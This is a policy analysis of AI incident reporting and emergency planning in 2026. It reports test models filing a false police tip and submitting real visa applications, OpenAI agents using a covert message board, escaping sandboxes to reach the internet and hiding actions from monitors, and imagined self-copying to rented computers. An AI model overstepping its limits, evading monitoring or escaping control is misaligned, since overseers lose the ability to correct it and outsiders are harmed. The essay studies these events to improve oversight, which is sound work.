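In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months.

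Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report, so a law requiring companies to report an incident within three days of discovering it would have made little difference. To shorten such delays, companies would have to monitor their agents more closely or check the records sooner.

Another Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October, at least four months after the first application. Noticing and correcting the fault in May could have prevented the August applications.

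Members of Congress have asked how closely Anthropic was monitoring its tests. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of the House, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the testing company Irregular had noticed unusual activity in certain test environments before 23 July. It also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. The office complained that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed this question.

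Outsiders know about the visa applications and the false tip because Anthropic disclosed them. These cases do not show that Anthropic is slower than its competitors, because a company that never searched its records would have no delays to disclose. GovAI notes that several jurisdictions already require companies to report incidents. Even so, the public has learned of recent incidents only from the companies themselves, victims, independent researchers and government testers.

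### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

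The visa applications prompted the task force's first action, as Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). It told developers they must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but did not specify a penalty.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists these as cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Michael became responsible for building a system for developers to warn the government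 of breaches, hacks and other incidents. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Two days later, Clayton said in a television interview that the visa case showed why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk (2026) quotes him on developers whose agents hack into websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

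The task force was more conciliatory in November. At a White House meeting, officials recommended that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cyber security incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI developers to report serious ones. They thought the agencies' existing standards for regulatory action might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk attributed this account to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg.

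On 3 December, members of the task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the administration in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for keeping models out of systems they should not enter, all by the end of December. By the end of January, each company would have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

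None of these deadlines concerned incident reporting, although Clayton had called it a central priority in October. Michael was still working with companies on reporting procedures in November. In Philadelphia, noticing the incident took most of the time. Better internal controls could help companies notice incidents sooner, but they would not ensure that anyone else heard about the incidents.

### The guidance of October 2026

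NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. NIST is the US government's standards institute, and CISA is its civilian cyber security agency.

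#### Control incidents and near-misses

The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise the limits its operator set. These limits may be explicit or implicit and include measures to keep people in charge of the agent. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, whereas in an ordinary cyber security incident a computer system or its information is the target. Some control incidents are also cyber security incidents, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but others have little to do with hacking. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists some of the guidance's examples, including an agent moving physical equipment without permission, contacting outsiders or making unauthorised payments.

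An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If someone hides malicious instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies do not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction helps people learn why agents misbehave, but ruling out an adversary can take a long time. A company that waits until it is sure of the cause could leave a victim uninformed.

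A control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. On 27 June, OpenAI staff found agents using an unauthorised message board, which would probably have qualified as at least a near-miss. If OpenAI had reported it, someone outside the company could have asked why the test was continuing.

Near-misses are useful to study because there may be many for each serious accident. Hoefer argues that a collection of reports could show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming behaviour rarely leads to harm. But such a collection would also include many trivial reports, as the American fusion centres discovered when they collected accounts of suspicious behaviour. The word "significant" in the definition of a control incident should keep some of these out, but it also lets companies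 decide that an awkward event was insignificant.

#### Evidence and reporting channels

Investigators can learn little from an incident if the company has deleted the records or changed the model. Under the guidance, companies should keep logs that an agent cannot easily tamper with. They should also preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the environment it was running in, as far as an investigation needs them. After reconstructing what the agent did, the company should look for the root cause and write a report.

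If AI investigators keep the model's weights and environment, they can put the same model in the same situation many times and see how often it misbehaves, which people investigating a terrorist attack cannot do. This could distinguish a rare accident from a tendency the model acquired in training.

Under the reporting practices, companies should meet any existing legal requirements, including duties to report cyber security incidents to CISA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that the agencies also want companies to voluntarily send information on control incidents and near-misses to specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA. Where appropriate, companies should tell the public as early as feasible.

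Because the guidance is voluntary, the agencies could publish it within three months of the Hugging Face breach and can revise it as AI agents change. But companies that take safety seriously are the most likely to follow it, and others may do nothing. If a company sends no reports, the agencies will not be able to tell whether it had no incidents or didn't report them.

In May, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, and NIST published the findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing as an area for future work. Participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures might develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If so, an early notice with a few technical details may protect other companies better than a complete report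 weeks later.

### What the law requires

The Hugging Face breach tested the reporting laws in California and the European Union, and GovAI found both inadequate. California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's AI safety law. A threshold this high keeps officials from being overwhelmed by reports, but they may learn of a dangerous pattern only after someone has been seriously harmed.

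OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident, or require developers to share the lessons routinely across the industry. European officials could therefore know exactly what happened while another developer was about to repeat the mistake.

GovAI made seven recommendations for improving these laws. American officials have at least begun to address all of them except better tracing of agents, though almost entirely through voluntary measures.

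| GovAI's recommendation | Related US federal steps by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near-misses | The October guidance invites companies to report them voluntarily |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The guidance deals mainly with training and testing |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Six companies agreed to hire external auditors, but to monitor safety rather than investigate particular incidents |
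| Specify which data developers must preserve | The guidance recommends keeping logs, model weights and test environments |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Officials advised agencies to limit liability for 12 months |
| Make developers plan and complete repairs, and share the lessons | The guidance asks for reports on causes and stronger controls before agents restart |

The lack of compulsion matters most for investigations and repairs. A company may be willing to admit that an incident happened but reluctant to pay for an outside investigation that could find its managers ignored a warning. Even when a weakness is identified, it may not be fixed, as the British response to Exercise Cygnus showed.

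Congress could make reporting compulsory nationwide. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win very large majorities, though he is less sure of this than of some other measures. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. They would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

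### Candour and legal exposure

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that someone suing or prosecuting the company would want the same information. The company's lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write as little as possible, or to delay a report until the lawyers have checked every sentence.

The administration has given companies mixed signals about this risk. Days after the September accord, the FTC took steps towards possible legal action against AI companies over the safety of their products. The FTC's chairman also sits on the task force whose officials later recommended limiting liability. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own AI task force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's task force has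 duties that include guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on evaluating companies' compliance measures.

A 12-month limit on liability would offer limited reassurance. The recommendation went to federal agencies, which cannot stop a private company from suing over a break-in. An engineer writing a frank report in the eleventh month would also worry that an agency could use it after the limit expired. Permanent protection for each report would address this worry better than a temporary reduction in enforcement.

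Too much protection would create the opposite problem. If reporting an incident excused a company from paying for the damage, it would have less reason to prevent the next one, and the victims would bear the cost. A better rule might prevent regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them act on facts they learned elsewhere. It could also deny protection to companies that report late without good reason. Such a rule would be consistent with Clayton's insistence on responsibility and the November recommendation.

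The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a partial model, since it protects companies that share technical warnings. The law has repeatedly expired, which is a reason to make any protection for reports of AI incidents last longer.

Another design would rely less on the government. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that AI companies would own jointly. It would enforce standards, pay for shared safety research and have the companies review one another's incidents. Each company could lose money if another were careless, so the reviewers would have a financial reason to be strict.

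Companies might speak more openly to an insurer than to a prosecutor, and engineers from a competing developer would understand the technical details. But these reviewers might also learn things they could use to improve their own products. The insurer's owners could also share an interest in keeping an embarrassing failure from the public. An insurer would therefore work better alongside a duty to tell victims and the government than in place of one.

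### Trade secrets

Companies have good commercial reasons to protect some of the information in an incident report. Full logs might reveal how a company trains its agents, and safety test results might reveal what an unreleased model can do. The government could also fail to keep this information secret, as it did with the classified documents that Chelsea Manning and Jack Teixeira leaked.

Different recipients need different details. The Philadelphia police needed to know that the tip was false and when it arrived. Another developer would want to know how an agent escaped from its test environment, and an investigator might need the logs and the model. A company can tell the police and other developers what they need without revealing much about how the model works. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a reason to restrict access to the full evidence, but only a weak reason to delay a warning.

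### Early warning of dangerous capabilities

Incident reports come after an agent has done something wrong or nearly done so. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposed that companies also report dangerous abilities when they first find them, to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of a new ability.

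The proposal divides the work among three groups. "Finders", who include company staff, government testers and independent researchers, discover what a model can do. A government coordinator receives their reports, decides which are urgent and forwards them to "defenders", who take action. For example, if a company found that its model could break into simulated computer networks by itself, CISA would check the result and arrange for critical infrastructure operators to use the model to find their own weaknesses.

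A separate working group would handle each kind of danger, including cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. A government AI testing body would handle any danger that did not fit a group until officials found a more suitable body. This rule addresses Schelling's point that everyone may assume somebody else is handling an unfamiliar threat.

The Federation wanted Congress to require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report incidents, a rule it expected to affect only a few companies. The proposal would exempt the reports from freedom of information requests in some circumstances and protect whistleblowers. The Federation estimated that a coordinator would cost $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report.

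The plan dates from when President Biden's executive order on AI was in force and already required some reports. The Federation then saw no immediate concern that the best models could greatly help malicious people or cause severe accidents, and recommended starting with a small system. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for a coordinator, but its budget may now be too low, especially if it also received reports of near-misses.

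Capability reports resemble strategic warning. If officials had received a report in early 2026 that OpenAI's models were becoming excellent hackers, they would have learned that a serious breach was possible, but several independent tests had shown much the same thing. They would not have learned that agents were using a secret message board or probing Hugging Face. Reports of near-misses can provide this more specific information. Officials with both kinds of report could better judge which near-misses were urgent, since an agent that escapes from a test is more dangerous if it can also break into real systems.

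### Whether an intelligence chief should lead

There is a reasonable case for giving Clayton a leading role. He heads the intelligence agencies, so he can compare companies' reports with secret intelligence on foreign governments. That comparison might show that an apparent accident was an attack.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objects that the appointments of Clayton and Michael frame AI safety as a matter of national security that requires secrecy. He fears this will overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), he argues that officials should openly explain decisions with such consequences for the public.

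The first cases support part of Toh's objection. A false police tip and a batch of unfinished visa applications are not obviously matters for an intelligence chief, and the people who most needed to know about the tip were city police. In July 2001, officials who heard in Washington about the al Qaeda threat could not send warnings to their own field offices. A reporting system led by an intelligence official could have the same weakness unless someone is responsible for writing versions of its reports that local organisations can read.

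The Federation considered placing its coordinator in one of several bodies, mainly in the departments of commerce, homeland security and energy, none of which was an intelligence agency. It thought companies might be less worried about reporting to a body within NIST, because NIST is not a regulator. Clayton's task force could settle the policy, and a civilian office could be the permanent recipient of the reports. That office could consult the intelligence agencies when it suspected a foreign attack.

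Responsibility for handling reports is still divided. The guidance directs companies to centres at NIST and the NSA, some cyber security reports must go to CISA, and Michael is designing another process. Nobody was responsible for the case of Mihdhar and Hazmi. To avoid a repeat, the administration could name one office that must acknowledge each report, warn anyone affected and check what the company does next.

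### The US testing centre

One of the offices due to receive reports is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of NIST that tests new AI models for the government. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why CAISSI's reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly stopped.

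The administration hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doing the job in addition to his own. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The reporting office that the Federation proposed would have used almost all of that budget, leaving little for testing models.

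Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

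More influence would be welcome, but the centre can gain it while continuing to publish. CAISSI could describe the types of failure it has found and withhold instructions that would help an attacker. If it stops publishing, developers will have to learn about one another's near-misses from journalists or from companies that choose to disclose them, and independent experts will be unable to check whether the centre's tests are any good.

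The centre's purpose has also become less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent firms that evaluate their safety practices, but the companies can restrict these firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked what role government testing plays if the largest developers also set up or hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a public body can compare incidents across companies, which an evaluator for a single developer cannot do. CAISSI could do this only if companies sent it their reports and it had enough staff to read them.

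## Contingency plans for AI emergencies

Reports of AI incidents protect people only if someone is ready to act on them. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, points out that the United States has no federal plan for responding when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. Researchers have been proposing such plans since 2024, and China has written part of one. When OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, the company had to improvise most of its response.

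### Three emergencies imagined in 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three imagined emergencies. In the first, a company uses AI to speed up its own research until nobody can control the result. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within a few months users find a cheap way around its safeguards against helping to make biological weapons.

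They found gaps in how the government would detect a threat, pass the news to senior officials and respond. Under the rules then in force, companies had to report the results of their safety tests, but not dangerous abilities that engineers noticed in other ways. A junior official who heard about such an ability might not know whom to alert, and a senior one might not see why an AI that is good at AI research is a security problem. National security officials had only recently begun to consider many of these situations. Nobody can recall stolen or published weights, so the proposals for the second and third scenarios were mostly about prevention.

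Wasil and colleagues wanted a government office that would forecast dangerous AI abilities, write response plans and alert the president in an emergency. The plans would have agreed triggers, and agencies would know their duties and practise them in regular drills. In the first scenario, the government would have 48 hours to halt work on the model, secure its weights and bring together experts on AI and national security. Halting a private company's work that quickly would require a legal order within hours, so a real plan would need to specify who could issue it and under which law.

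They suggested that officials interview researchers at the leading developers regularly, perhaps every month. This is one of their simpler ideas, and it looks better since the Hugging Face breach. An interviewer who asked OpenAI's staff about unexpected behaviour might have heard of the agents' covert message board before the attack in July, if the staff had thought it worth mentioning.

### Designs for a loss of control

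Later proposals have mostly concerned AI systems that escape human control. RAND published two reports on planning for this in 2025. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), one is a framework that emphasises coordination among many organisations, and the other outlines the institutions a response would require. A third RAND study in 2025 considered drastic ways to stop an escaped system worldwide, including shutting down the internet.

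#### Deciding what counts as an emergency

A contingency plan needs a clear trigger, but experts disagree about what "loss of control" means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found that some required an AI more intelligent than people, while others required only a capable machine. Some also implied that people could never regain control. Officials using different definitions might raise the alarm over a minor fault or miss an early sign of a serious problem.

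One proposal divides loss of control into three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

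The Hugging Face breach was probably a deviation on this scale. That suggests a company and its victim can handle such an event without a national emergency. But a trigger based only on damage, like California's reporting threshold, would miss events that do little harm but reveal a dangerous weakness.

The rest of the playbook is mainly about prevention. Stix and colleagues advise operators to consider where they are using an AI system, what it can reach from there and what it has permission to do. Operators can restrict all three without understanding the system's motives. Stix and colleagues also call for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, but they discuss these in less detail.

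#### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher considers what to do after people have lost control of AI. He distinguishes accidents, such as large numbers of agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, from cases where an AI system deliberately resists. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For a system that resists, he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures authorised by people, because the system may adapt to each one.

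| Severity | Accident | Deliberate resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic off switches, isolated environments and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems and use of other AI against them |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks and limits on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power and a coordinated international response |
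| Class 2 | Shutdowns in several countries and separation of infrastructure at borders | Shutdown of power and production, even at the cost of catastrophic damage |

Officials have to know which kind of incident they are facing to use the table. That was not obvious in July, when OpenAI's agents appeared to be resisting deliberately, although they were apparently only trying to do better on a test. Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases will be mixed, and he leaves detection and verification outside his framework. A practical plan would therefore begin with steps that help in either kind of incident, such as cutting off the system's network access.

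The framework is more useful for considering who must authorise each measure and whether they would. Companies and regulators could install many circuit breakers now with little political risk, but shutting down a national network would need approval from the country's top leaders. They will be more willing to approve it if they know that supplies of food, medicine and power can withstand the shutdown. If a plan's only strong measure is to switch off the power grid, a future president could be left without an option that anyone would recommend, as Clinton and Bush were before September 2001.

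### Working out what a government must be able to do

Governments usually prepare for the risks they consider most likely and most harmful. This approach works better for floods than for AI. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those expected to occur less than once in 100,000 years. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests a method that does not require estimating how likely an AI disaster is.

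The planners first collect varied scenarios of four kinds: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyber attacks that use AI. For each kind they choose three yes-or-no features, then look for scenarios that fit each of the eight possible combinations. For cyber attacks, the features are whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few people have the technology, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Choosing the features beforehand helps keep planners from concentrating on one familiar danger. The US government once used 15 scenarios for national planning, and 12 of them concerned terrorism.

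Next, the planners list what a government might need to do. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For every scenario, raters then answer three questions about each capability:

1. Would the government need it?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Is there no realistic substitute?

They also score its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. A government can then apply whatever rule it prefers. A cautious government might look for "no-regret" capabilities, which help in many scenarios without doing serious harm to others. Another might care only about preventing the worst outcomes.

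Mengesha and colleagues tried this on 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list and judged that governments would have to prepare all but one in advance. Existing institutions could improvise part of the response to biological and cyber attacks, but much less of the response to a loss of control. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, containing a model in use came first. It was decisive in 32% of scenarios, compared with 4% for mobilising institutions.

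In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a single gap could ruin the response. For example, if a government had an independent 90% chance of performing each of 12 tasks, it would perform all 12 only about 28% of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent, since an agency that handles one task well may be good at others too.

The researchers emphasise that their results are provisional. They did the rating themselves, and no more than two people judged any capability. Rating all 65 capabilities against all 28 scenarios would take 1,820 judgements from each set of raters. The method also does not include triggers for action, so these would have to come from another source.

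In 2026, Britain's Cabinet Office led an assessment of all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities, but no body was responsible for working out what an AI emergency would require across departments. This finding does not depend on the ratings. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking whether it already has working contacts with developers, suppliers and allies, neither of which takes many resources. They cite research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that governments built such contacts during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic rather than beforehand.

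### American readiness

#### The "Day After" games

RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games that examined how American leaders might handle a crisis caused by advanced AI. The games were held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, acted as the president's most senior national security advisers. In the scenario, China ran an information campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI. Physical attacks on AI infrastructure followed.

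The players struggled to identify who was responsible quickly enough to be useful, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak. State and local officials would probably face the problem first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The players also found no adequate way for allies to identify the attacker and respond together.

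RAND recommends playbooks for responding to incidents, better government knowledge of AI development, and a clear leader for campaigns that cross state lines. The two-hour game, whose players included law students, cannot show how a real cabinet would perform. Its scenario also involved a human enemy, which an accident in a company's laboratory would not. But the difficulty of identifying the attacker is realistic, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

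#### The 2025 assessment

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that the government's arrangements were insufficient. It assessed three abilities: knowing what AI can do, changing policy quickly and containing an incident. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had laid foundations for all three, but it had gaps and left unclear who had the authority to carry it out.

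CNAS wanted the government's AI testing centre to lead work on AI risks across federal agencies, with enough funding to do so. It also recommended contingency plans for specific scenarios, regular exercises with companies, and a review after each incident. The White House has since given the coordinating role to its Super Intelligence Force. This may give the work more political weight, but it leaves the technical experts further from the decisions.

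#### Finding experts in time

Even an agency with clear authority would need people who understand the system that has gone wrong. LawAI, a legal research institute, found that most such experts work outside government and that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret security clearance usually takes several months more, and the highest clearances can take over a year, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion lasted three days.

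Government rules create some of the obstacles to bringing in AI specialists. Many specialists in the United States are not citizens and cannot get a security clearance. Others own shares in AI companies, which may create a conflict of interest. One arrangement lets outside employers share the cost of lending staff to the government, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is.

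LawAI makes six recommendations and thinks that only one, a national AI reserve corps, might be enough by itself. Its members would get clearances beforehand, train together and leave their normal jobs for short periods during a crisis. This would make experts available quickly enough, but many would come from the companies whose failures they had to investigate. The corps would need enough members from universities and non-profits to keep developers' employees out of decisions about their own employers. Another recommendation, paying outside experts a retainer so that they can start at once, would be quicker to arrange.

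### What China has planned

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write that this suggests the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes as well as ordinary software faults.

A Chinese standards committee issued more detailed guidance in September 2025, which sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidance follows the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. China has used the same sequence for natural disasters, accidents and disease outbreaks, so officials would not have to learn a new system during an AI emergency.

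The weakness is the technical content. Zhang and colleagues found that the existing measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic abilities and commit in advance to specific safeguards for models that have them. This would strengthen the first two phases of the Chinese system more than the last two. The guidance is also meant for companies that provide generative AI services, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test.

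China is ahead of the United States in that it includes AI on its national list of emergencies and has a standard sequence of responses. This does not prove that China would respond better, just as Britain's written pandemic strategy did not guarantee a good response to the pandemic in 2020.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and hold a wider dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "SI" and Beijing calls it "AI".

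Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). But as of 17 November, neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

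Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement may still restrain the two leaders, but their officers would have no text to follow.

The channel could be valuable if an escaped American model attacked Chinese computers, because Beijing might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. The nuclear hotlines of the Cold War, to which people have compared it, are an imperfect precedent because governments know where their own missiles are, whereas OpenAI did not know in July what its own agents had done. A useful agreement would therefore require each country's developers to report such incidents to their own government quickly. It would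 also need a rule for uncertain cases, since a government that waits until it is sure may send its warning too late.

### OpenAI's training pauses

A developer can respond to an emergency by stopping work on its most capable models. OpenAI did this twice in 2026.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face breach, and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI had defined that level in advance, so the response was not wholly improvised.

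OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The safety work included securing research environments and expanding monitoring of models' reasoning. Ten days after announcing the pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Fortune (2026).

About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it suspended training and internal use of its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days.

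During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents got out of their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They exploited unknown flaws in other people's software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The company fixed the problems, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Training resumed on 1 October.

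These tests were a better basis for restarting than a fixed number of days. But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and did not announce the restart until 23 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

Outside review was limited. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

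A plan agreed beforehand could have specified the tests required for a restart and given an outside body access to confirm the results. Such a plan would matter more in a longer pause. A developer can probably stop for 11 days without serious harm to its business, but it could lose its lead if it stopped for several months. In September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. A company that expects to be the only one stopping has a strong reason to decide that stopping is unnecessary.

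### The developers' private plans

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been working through scenarios in which an AI damages banking, communications, power or water supplies. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios, but said it does not regard them as inevitable.

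One subject is reportedly how to educate Congress after a major incident, when lawmakers might try to slow or stop AI development. This is sensible because legislators would need technical advice quickly. But companies have a commercial interest in what Congress decides, so it would be better for lawmakers to have their own advisers before a crisis.

Private exercises do little to help the other organisations that would have to respond, such as power companies, because they cannot practise a plan they have never seen. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* cites a report by Guidelight AI Standards, a group that studies developers' safety practices. The report found that few leading developers had published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control. Some may have kept their plans private, perhaps to avoid helping an attacker, but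 they could still share contact details, the first steps and the points at which they would need outside help.

### An illustrative example: a model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues use the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to computers rented from a cloud company. Suppose the developer is American and the cloud company is in another country. The table sets out what would have to happen and who was responsible for it in late 2026.

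| Part of the plan | What would have to happen | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the copy | The developer on its own systems, but nobody clearly on the rented computers |
| Trigger | The event becomes a government emergency | Nobody: the October guidance defines a control incident but only invites companies to report it |
| Decision-maker | One official takes charge | Nobody, while the Super Intelligence Force is still deciding policy |
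| Legal authority | The cloud company shuts down the machines and preserves the evidence | The cloud company, or its own government if it refuses |
| Resources | Specialists look for other copies | The developer's staff, since the government would need months to hire its own |
| Warning other countries | Foreign governments learn that the model's actions are not an American attack | Unclear, even for China, because the new channel has no announced staff |
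| Ending the emergency | Someone confirms that no copies remain | Nobody |

The cloud company could probably turn off the machines within minutes of learning which ones they were. Most of the delay would come earlier, while the developer worked out what had happened and decided whom to tell. If the cloud company wanted proof before cutting off a paying customer, an American agency might have to ask a foreign government for help without knowing which official to call.

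Planners can easily overlook how an emergency ends. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once people relax their restrictions. The developer would be best able to recognise a copy, but would also be eager to declare the danger over and resume work. Someone else should decide when the emergency is over, using the developer's evidence.

Closing most of these gaps does not require new technology. The administration could name a lead official for this kind of incident, agree on an emergency contact at each large cloud company and decide what evidence would justify a shutdown. The legal power to order one might require an act of Congress. Persuading other countries to cooperate would take longer still, which is a reason to start with the countries where most of the computers are.

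### Whether the plans would work

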